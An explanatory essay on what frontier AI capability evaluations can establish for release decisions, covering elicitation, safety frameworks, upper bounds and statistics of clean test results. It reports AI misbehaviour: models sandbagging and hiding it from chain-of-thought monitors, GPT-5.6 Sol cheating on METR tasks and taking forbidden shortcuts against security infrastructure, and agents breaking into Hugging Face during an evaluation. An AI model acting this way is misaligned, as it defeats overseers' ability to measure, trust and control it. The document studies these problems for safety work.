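# What capability evaluations can and cannot establish about whether a frontier AI system should be deployed

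## How test results enter a release decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when testers prompt, equip or train it to perform as well as possible. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, run these tests during training and again before release. They concentrate on a few abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer systems, and automating AI research. Government institutes test some of the same systems. The companies use the results to help decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from the system's abilities, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its use or restricting access.

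For some years, test results were mostly reassuring. As late as April 2025, OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its confidence rested on its models not yet being capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or computer security, even without safeguards. This is an inability argument, the argument that a system is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber ability in that framework and would be released soon. A test result alone could not have justified that decision, so OpenAI also needed other kinds of evidence about how Astra behaves and how well its protections work.

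### The kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest capability evaluations to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, contains questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are closely related to what an attacker would want to know. Developers can quickly run a question set on every new version of a model, but it mostly measures knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

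An agent task gives the system tools and a goal and lets it work through many steps. On SWE-bench, the system has to resolve real software problems that users reported on GitHub. On ExploitBench, it has to write an exploit, a working program that attacks through a known security flaw.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the system themselves and follow up whatever looks promising. In expert-led tests at OpenAI, Astra found unreported flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. The term causes some confusion because people also use "red-teaming" for attempts to break a system's safeguards, which test those safeguards rather than its capabilities.

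Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2024 RAND trial in which participants planned a biological attack on paper. The participants' expertise explained the quality of their plans better than access to a language model did. The models in that trial are long out of date, but its design is still standard.

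Developers do not run every test on every model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the industry body's members, who are large developers, they often begin by comparing the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, they may stop there. If not, they can test for a bottleneck, a skill such as laboratory technique that experts believe holds novices back. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they can have novices work through a long, harmless simulation of an attack, with and without the model. Each step takes more resources than the last and gives stronger evidence. The first comparison is attractive because it takes so few resources, but it depends on the developer having been right that the older model was safe.

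### Four questions that people run together

Can the system do the dangerous thing? Will it do it? Do the safeguards hold? Is releasing it worthwhile? People use the word "safe" for a good answer to any one of these. Each needs its own evidence, and OpenAI's post on Astra is a convenient place to see this, because it contains figures on the first three. (All of them are OpenAI's own.)

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a capability test. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws.

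Whether a system will misuse such an ability depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do in ordinary use rather than what it can do. To test this, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks in which they could take a forbidden shortcut by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol took the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra, the more capable model, therefore behaved better, at least in that setting, and nobody could have predicted this from the exploit scores. OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards and warns that the figures do not describe normal production use.

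To test the safeguards, OpenAI collected requests that try to trick a model into forbidden cyber work. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while Sol refused 59%. The other 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters and account monitoring, so the refusal rate measures one of several safeguards.

The post gives no numbers on the fourth question. OpenAI names a benefit, that defenders can find and repair flaws, and a drawback, that the extra checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

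### One test, from threat to decision

A developer gets from a possible harm to a release decision in seven steps: threat model, proxy task, elicitation, score, capability threshold, required safeguards, and decision. Each step needs an assumption that the test does not supply. Suppose, for example, that a developer has a new model, M, and is worried about ransomware. This case and the figures that follow are invented.

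The developer's staff and outside specialists first write a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. For example, a criminal group of ordinary skill gets into a hospital's network with a stolen password, moves through the network to the central servers, encrypts the patient records and demands money. The specialists think most such groups fail today at the middle stage, moving through the network, so the developer decides to test that stage. This assumes that they have chosen the right threat model. If M would in fact help criminals mostly by writing persuasive emails that harvest passwords, the later steps will not reveal this, however carefully they are carried out.

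The developer cannot test M on a real hospital's network, so it builds a proxy task of 40 small simulated networks. In each one, M starts on an ordinary user's laptop and has to reach a protected file on the central server. As CSET points out, safety tests in general can only measure such intermediate factors. The developer then assumes that M would succeed or fail in a real hospital as it does in the simulation. That assumption is open to doubt. The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because no staff are watching for intruders, but they are also harder because they lack the forgotten, unpatched machines that intruders look for.

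The testers next try to draw out the system's best performance, which is called elicitation. They take a version of M without refusal training, give it a command line and the usual attack tools, allow ten attempts per network and spend two weeks improving the instructions. They are assuming that nobody outside will get much more out of M than they did, for as long as it is in use. A low score can also mislead if the model refused or deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging, and the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to check for both. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who cannot overcome sandbagging should work from a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

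M reaches the file at least once in 26 of the 40 networks, but on the first attempt in only 11. Which number is more relevant depends on the threat. The first applies to a criminal who can fail quietly and try again, while the second is closer to the situation of one whom a single failure would expose. Relying on either number means assuming that the 40 networks are a fair sample and that M did not see them in training. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a frontier assessment increasingly needs to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test set-up, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Without those details, a reader can conclude very little from a result of "26 of 40".

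Months earlier, the developer had set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or hold the system back. It set the threshold at half the networks, which M exceeds if the count is 26 but falls well below if the count is 11. If the developer did not also fix the counting rule in advance, it can now choose whether M exceeds the threshold. Even with the rule fixed, specialists had to judge that the danger rises appreciably at around 20 networks and not at 8 or 35.

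The developer accepts the score of 26 and adds three safeguards: refusal training, a filter that looks for intrusion work, and identity checks for security professionals who want fuller access. The score doesn't measure whether these safeguards work, so a separate team spends a month attacking them. The developer assumes that real attackers will be no more patient or inventive than that team.

Finally, the executives decide whether to release M. They have to weigh the remaining risk against what M offers its users. They also have to consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen without it, since criminals may already have something just as good. The test on the 40 networks provides no evidence on either question, so executives who treat it as settling the decision are assuming answers to both.

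### Degrees of deployment

The executives can decide to use a system only inside the company, offer it to selected customers, open it to everyone through an app or a programming interface, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. These options differ in the deployment context, meaning the system's users, tools, instructions, safeguards and setting. They also differ in how much the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

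An AI system can cause harm during internal use, before any customer is involved. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

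A score that is acceptable for one degree of deployment may well be unacceptable for another. When only selected customers have access, the developer knows who has the system. OpenAI chose this for Astra's most advanced cyber functions, which go first to a small group of testers. General access adds users the developer doesn't know, though it can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes most of these controls. OpenAI's case for open-weight models recommends them to institutions that must keep sensitive data under local control, but a model run locally is also outside the developer's filters and monitoring. Little then remains of the sixth step in M's chain, so the argument for release depends much more on the ability result.

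### How three companies tie results to action

Several large developers have published frameworks that set out how they will act on test results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks all specify in advance a set of abilities that would bring intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. Some prescribe particular safeguards once a model has such an ability, while others call for a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place.

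Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case review before external launch. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Anthropic began with firmer triggers. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) paired levels of ability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) moved away from such hard commitments. The policy still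 has thresholds, one of which Anthropic revised in May 2026. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from July 8, is built around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports with provision for external review, and the old levels are now in an appendix. Test results therefore enter the decision mainly as evidence in a written risk assessment.

OpenAI's framework is closest to the chain in the invented case. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

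| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits across many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
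| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches the High level in either of the first two areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it outside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

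OpenAI first used the upper threshold with Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical ability and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did this before it had a positive finding, which came on September 1 in the same post in which OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. No single score had crossed a line as M's 26 did. The threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI reached its conclusion from benchmarks and expert tests taken together.

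Decisions about safeguards leave similar room for judgement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work, and so commits the company to little. The Astra release gives this objection some force, because outsiders have no published standard to compare with the model's 91.5% refusal rate on tricky requests.

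OpenAI no longer thinks the framework is enough. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, it promised a revision that would cover training as well as deployment. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for the safety documents that should precede further frontier training, and said that a framework to codify them was in preparation. The company's safety news page listed no new edition among its posts from October 7 to November 9. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes shared standards for the whole industry. The latest published edition of the framework is from April 2025, when OpenAI could still rely on what its models were unable to do.

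## What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

In the invented test of 40 simulated networks, model M reached the protected file at least once in 26. If nothing went wrong with the test, those successes show that M can break into networks of that kind when it has those tools, those instructions and up to ten attempts. M may lack the skill needed for the other 14, but the testers may also have written poor instructions, stopped too early or supplied a tool that didn't work, and M may have refused or held back. A success therefore gives a lower bound on the system's ability (a level it has at least), but a failure alone doesn't give an upper bound (a level it certainly does not exceed).

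This is awkward for developers because an inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's ability. If M's developer wants to release it without safeguards on the ground that it cannot help with ransomware, the developer has to show that M's ability is below the dangerous level.

### The argument against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Testers see only the performance that their own elicitation methods produce, and they have no principled way to tell whether other methods would produce better performance. Someone may later train the model further or write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work over many steps. A model can also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, which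 researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might therefore complete the whole task once someone gives it the right material.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let data spill past the memory a program has set aside for it. With new scaffolding from a later effort called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the first score as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of at least 14. We can't tell from one dramatic case how large the gap usually is, though, and Barnett and Thiergart say that gains from better methods have been steadier on other benchmarks.

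The argument seems hard to dispute as a claim about certainty, because no number of failures can prove that every possible method would fail. But nobody demands certainty before a release. Barnett and Thiergart's more important claim is that a failure on its own isn't even strong evidence of inability. Whether that is true depends on how hard the testers tried. Specialists who spend a month on an unrestricted version of a model without success have learned more than they would from an afternoon with a question set. It is hard to say how much more, because no one has a good measure of how much ability a given amount of effort leaves undiscovered.

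### When evaluators only need to beat attackers

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Attackers can only use the abilities they manage to draw out of the model, so evaluators don't need to find its true limit. Suppose attackers can draw out ability up to level A, evaluators reach level T, and serious danger begins at level D. If A ≤ T < D, attackers remain below the dangerous level even if the model's true limit is far above it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that causes harm on its own initiative. Such a system might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out, so evaluators would need to find its true limit.

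For misuse, then, the question is whether T really is at least as high as A. The two authors set out what this requires in that paper and in an earlier one, *Declare and Justify* (2024):

- Evaluators must think of every route to harm that attackers could find.
- Success at the proxy task must be necessary for the harm. Otherwise an attacker may get there by a path that never requires the skill the model lacks.
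- Evaluators must have some advantage in elicitation. They might use a version without safety training and fine-tune it (train it further) on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access.
- Attackers must have less skill and fewer resources than the evaluators. This is plausible for amateurs. For states it is doubtful, and hard to check because the relevant information is classified.
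- The developer must keep the weights secret, because a thief could do everything that the evaluators did.

Publishing the weights immediately removes the evaluators' advantage in elicitation, because attackers can then fine-tune the same model as they like. Attackers also have more time than the testers, who had a few weeks and the methods available then. A published model stays available, so attackers can use better scaffolding as people invent it. A model's failure on a test is therefore much weaker support for publishing its weights than for offering it through a monitored service.

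Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations could in principle meet these conditions but did not in practice. They also considered the more reassuring possibility that sophisticated attackers might not bother to draw out a model's abilities when their own experts could do the work. This was reasonable for models below expert level, but it is less convincing for a model that finds flaws experts have missed or does an expert's work for much less money.

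### How much more effort finds

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has since measured how frontier models' results change when they get much larger computing budgets than evaluators normally allow. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When a model reaches the limit, the attempt ends and the testers record a failure.

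One of AISI's cyber tasks, "The Last Ones", takes a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, no tested model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Much smaller token limits are common. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million in its February 2026 estimate of the cyber trend. Under that limit, every tested model would have failed "The Last Ones", and the testers could not have learned which models were able to solve it with more tokens.

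On cyber tasks generally, AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If g is the gain per doubling, the success rate at budget B is approximately

s(B) = s(B₀) + g × log₂(B/B₀),

where B₀ is the budget that the testers started with. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling (both figures are invented). At 40 million tokens, four doublings later, it succeeds 30% of the time. Reaching 40% takes 160 million. AISI warns that it ran enough attempts to show the pattern but too few to fix the true success rates precisely.

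Evaluators can therefore choose a limit by estimating what a plausible attacker would spend and testing at least up to that amount. They can't safely reuse last year's limit. The Decoder reports that newer models gain far more from extra computing than older ones, so a low limit understates the newest models' capabilities most. It may also make a new model look no better than an older one already judged safe, and some developers stop testing after that comparison.

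Refusals distort scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's results on 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This method sets a limit on how much refusals could have lowered the score, but only for these questions asked in this way. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities, instead left refused questions out of its scores.

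Testing a version without refusal training avoids some of this guesswork, but that version is not always stronger. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, that version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score.

### Sandbagging

The cases so far assume that the model does its best or openly declines. A model might instead sandbag because it has recognised a test and has some reason to look weak. Training can also produce hidden underperformance by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only suppresses it. A dishonest developer might also train a model to fail the official tests.

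Sandbagging is hard to detect because a tester has to know what the model could have done, which is usually what the test was meant to find out. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that gets round this problem by asking the same kind of question in two ways. One version contains only the task. The other adds a note saying that the task is part of a dangerous-capability evaluation and that models scoring too high will have the capability removed. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging, provided that the model doesn't recognise the plain version as a test too.

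Another way to detect deliberate failure comes from neuropsychologists, who use it to identify patients faking memory loss. Someone who truly can't answer 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each will get about 15 right by guessing. A patient who gets only 5 right has probably recognised the correct answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in particular positions and did not systematically avoid the correct ones, so they did not show the sign that gives away human fakers.

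*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams drawn from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B and trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It could also give any model harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as using double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It accused all three honest models and missed one sandbagger, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five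 correctly.

Training reliably undid the sandbagging. After a single worked example from the relevant test, both sandbaggers performed at full strength. Some honest models also improved, so the blue team couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs the higher score and doesn't have to know why the first one was low.

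It is less clear how far to trust this remedy. Worked examples from other tests didn't help, and all the tasks had definite right answers. The researchers also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Barnett and Thiergart had already raised a more basic objection, that testers can't supply worked examples of an attack no human has invented yet.

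Developers have also relied on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic, for example, had a model look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reasoned that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubted that this would remain true.

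The results for Astra support his doubt. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That is still far above guessing, so the neuropsychologists' check would have missed the sandbagging. OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, and a monitor reading its chain of thought then caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

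Astra was following instructions in these tests, so the results are evidence that it can hide underperformance, but not that it does so when nobody asks. OpenAI takes some comfort from a separate finding that Astra seems unable to conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. But this conclusion also rests on failed attempts, and *GPT-6 Astra*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, calls it unjustified.

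Better detection may come from studying what happens inside a sandbagging model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) attempts this with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers acknowledge that their account could help an auditor bring out hidden ability, but could also help a bad actor train sandbagging that resists the auditor.

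### What counts as a success

A recorded success can also mislead. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description of a particular flaw and asked for an exploit. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, recalled a different one from the following year, and used it to take control of the program. The result shows that Astra ran its own code on the target, but it is much weaker evidence that Astra can build an exploit from a description, which the task was meant to test.

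METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had a harder version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

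Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

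| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest figure comes closest to a lower bound, since it gives credit only for work done within the rules. It isn't an upper bound, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't taken the shortcut. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure mixes two abilities. A model that extracts a hidden answer has shown that it can get around the protections of a test environment, which matters for computer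 security, but it hasn't shown that it can do 270 hours of software engineering.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test of Sol did not establish it.

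### What outside evaluators are able to try

A failure is also less informative when the evaluators could try only a few methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing outside evaluators' access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might be suitable |
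|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought or a version without refusal training | Minimal, such as the system's standing instructions and tools | A minor update, or a model posing low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tune on the evaluators' own data and see output probabilities and some internal activity | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A significant jump in ability |
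| AL3 | White-box: see all internal activity and train towards a goal of the evaluators' choosing | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

In Taylor and colleagues' contest, only further training reliably restored the sandbaggers' performance, and black-box evaluators can't train the model. For Sol, METR received both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought. That is generous by recent standards, but it is still black-box access. METR could look for signs of sandbagging in what Sol wrote, but had no reported way to remove sandbagging through training.

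Time limits have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests, but they rarely have time to build scaffolding for the particular model or to repeat failed attempts, which is the kind of work that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. But longer access can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version evaluators tested differs from the one people use.

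In OpenAI's card for Astra, some of the outside testers say that their results support few conclusions. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days to test the model and found low rates of misbehaviour. It said that these rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because the time was short and partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

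Outside evaluators may also not be free to publish what they find. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information.

### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Developers once relied heavily on models failing tests as evidence of safety. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart describe the procedure behind the early safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was much the same as the one M's developer followed, moving from a threat model to a proxy task to protective action. The frameworks assumed, without saying so, that a model that fails the task is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and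 to stop development if the justification was inadequate.

In their frameworks, developers also extended the argument to models that did not yet exist. They looked for precursor abilities, simpler skills they expected to appear before the dangerous ones, and took their absence as grounds to continue training. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for the next round of tests to detect them. Barnett and Thiergart saw no good reason to count on either.

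The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities weakened at different times in different areas. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Later that year, METR could still judge that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a step with low risk of automating AI research or escaping human control, partly because its time horizon was only about 2 hours 42 minutes.

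By September 2026, OpenAI was reaching a different kind of conclusion about Astra in each risk area. In cybersecurity, it had moved from "cannot rule out" in August to finding that Astra was at the Critical level. In biology and chemistry, it treated Astra as High "precautionarily" because Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. In AI self-improvement, it placed Astra below High.

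The inability argument can also still be made at higher capability levels. OpenAI decided that Astra did not need Critical safeguards in biology because it scored below the threshold on all four new tests for that level. On one, predicting whether engineered viruses would assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On another, predicting which animals' cells a set of bat coronaviruses could enter, the best result was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI says in the same card that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, and that the thresholds for the newer tests were difficult to set. The argument is therefore more convincing for the second test than for the first, where a modest improvement in elicitation might close the gap.

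A "cannot rule out" finding means that the developer's tests, given any remaining doubts about elicitation, no longer support the claim that the model is below the threshold. It does not mean that the model has the ability, and it gives no probability that it does. It also does not mean that anyone would succeed in causing harm, which depends on much besides the model.

On Barnett and Thiergart's strict view, a developer can never rule out a dangerous ability, so the statement that it cannot do so would be true of every model. The statement is informative only if the developer has a standard for ruling one out and says what changed. A model may have come close to the threshold on demanding tests, or the tests may have become too easy to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. Both seem to have contributed to Astra's biology rating. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra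 passed are saturated, meaning that recent models score too high for the results to distinguish between them, and it says that laboratory studies with human participants might still overturn the rating.

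## How much a clean result proves

Suppose M's testers had no doubts about their elicitation, and M failed every attempt on every network. This would be a clean result, a test run in which the dangerous outcome never occurred. A model that refuses every harmful request on a list also produces one. Both results come from a limited number of trials, and a model that does the dangerous thing once in a thousand trials will often get through a few hundred without doing it. A clean result can therefore show that the outcome is uncommon, but not that it never happens.

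### The rule of three

If the outcome occurs at a true rate p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have been too lucky to believe. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

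p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper confidence bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what we believed before the test. The idea is an old one in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that seeing no adverse events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

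*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the bound for some widely used safety tests. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a clean result leaves open a harmful-output rate of up to 0.57%. A clean result on a 2,100-question version of another test, SafetyBench, leaves open a rate of up to 0.14%. For a service that receives 10 million relevant requests a day, a rate of 0.14% would mean about 14,000 harmful outputs daily, even if the test requests were exactly like the real ones. To bound the rate at one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials, and the service might still produce ten harmful outputs a day.

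A low success rate also gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one in 174 chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 120 attempts.

The bound applies to one model with particular tools, instructions and scoring rules. Someone with better elicitation methods may get a higher success rate, so even 3 million clean trials wouldn't establish the upper bound on ability required for an inability argument.

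### Common harms and rare ones

The rule of three gives the range of rates that remain plausible. To know how far a clean result should change our minds, we need a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying our odds that the system is risky before the test by this ratio gives the odds we should hold afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

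For a clean result the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ,

where p₁ is the harm rate of the risky system and p₀ that of the acceptable one. Kaur usually sets p₀ at half of p₁. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.073. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the risky one at about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, and the 50% falls only to 44%. The difference arises because a system with a 1% harm rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so its silence is surprising. At 0.1% we would expect half a failure, and seeing none is unremarkable.

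Kaur also calculates the risk of false certification, the chance that a system with a given harm rate still produces a clean result. The table shows how many independent clean prompts are needed to keep that risk below 5%, and how many are needed to reduce the odds of the risky hypothesis by a given factor.

| Harm rate of the risky system | False certification below 5% | Odds cut by half | Odds cut tenfold |
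|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times longer. AdvBench is long enough only for the entries in the top row. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials. Within that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of feasible size can certify that common harms are acceptably rare, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms.

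The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and I see no good way to dispute it.

The limit of 100,000 trials is easier to question. An automated test with short answers might easily exceed it, while a test that needs hours of agent work or expert marking would fall far short. Kaur also doesn't claim that the rate of any particular catastrophic harm is below the boundary, since nobody has good measurements of those rates. How small the likelihood ratio must be before a release depends on how bad a mistake would be.

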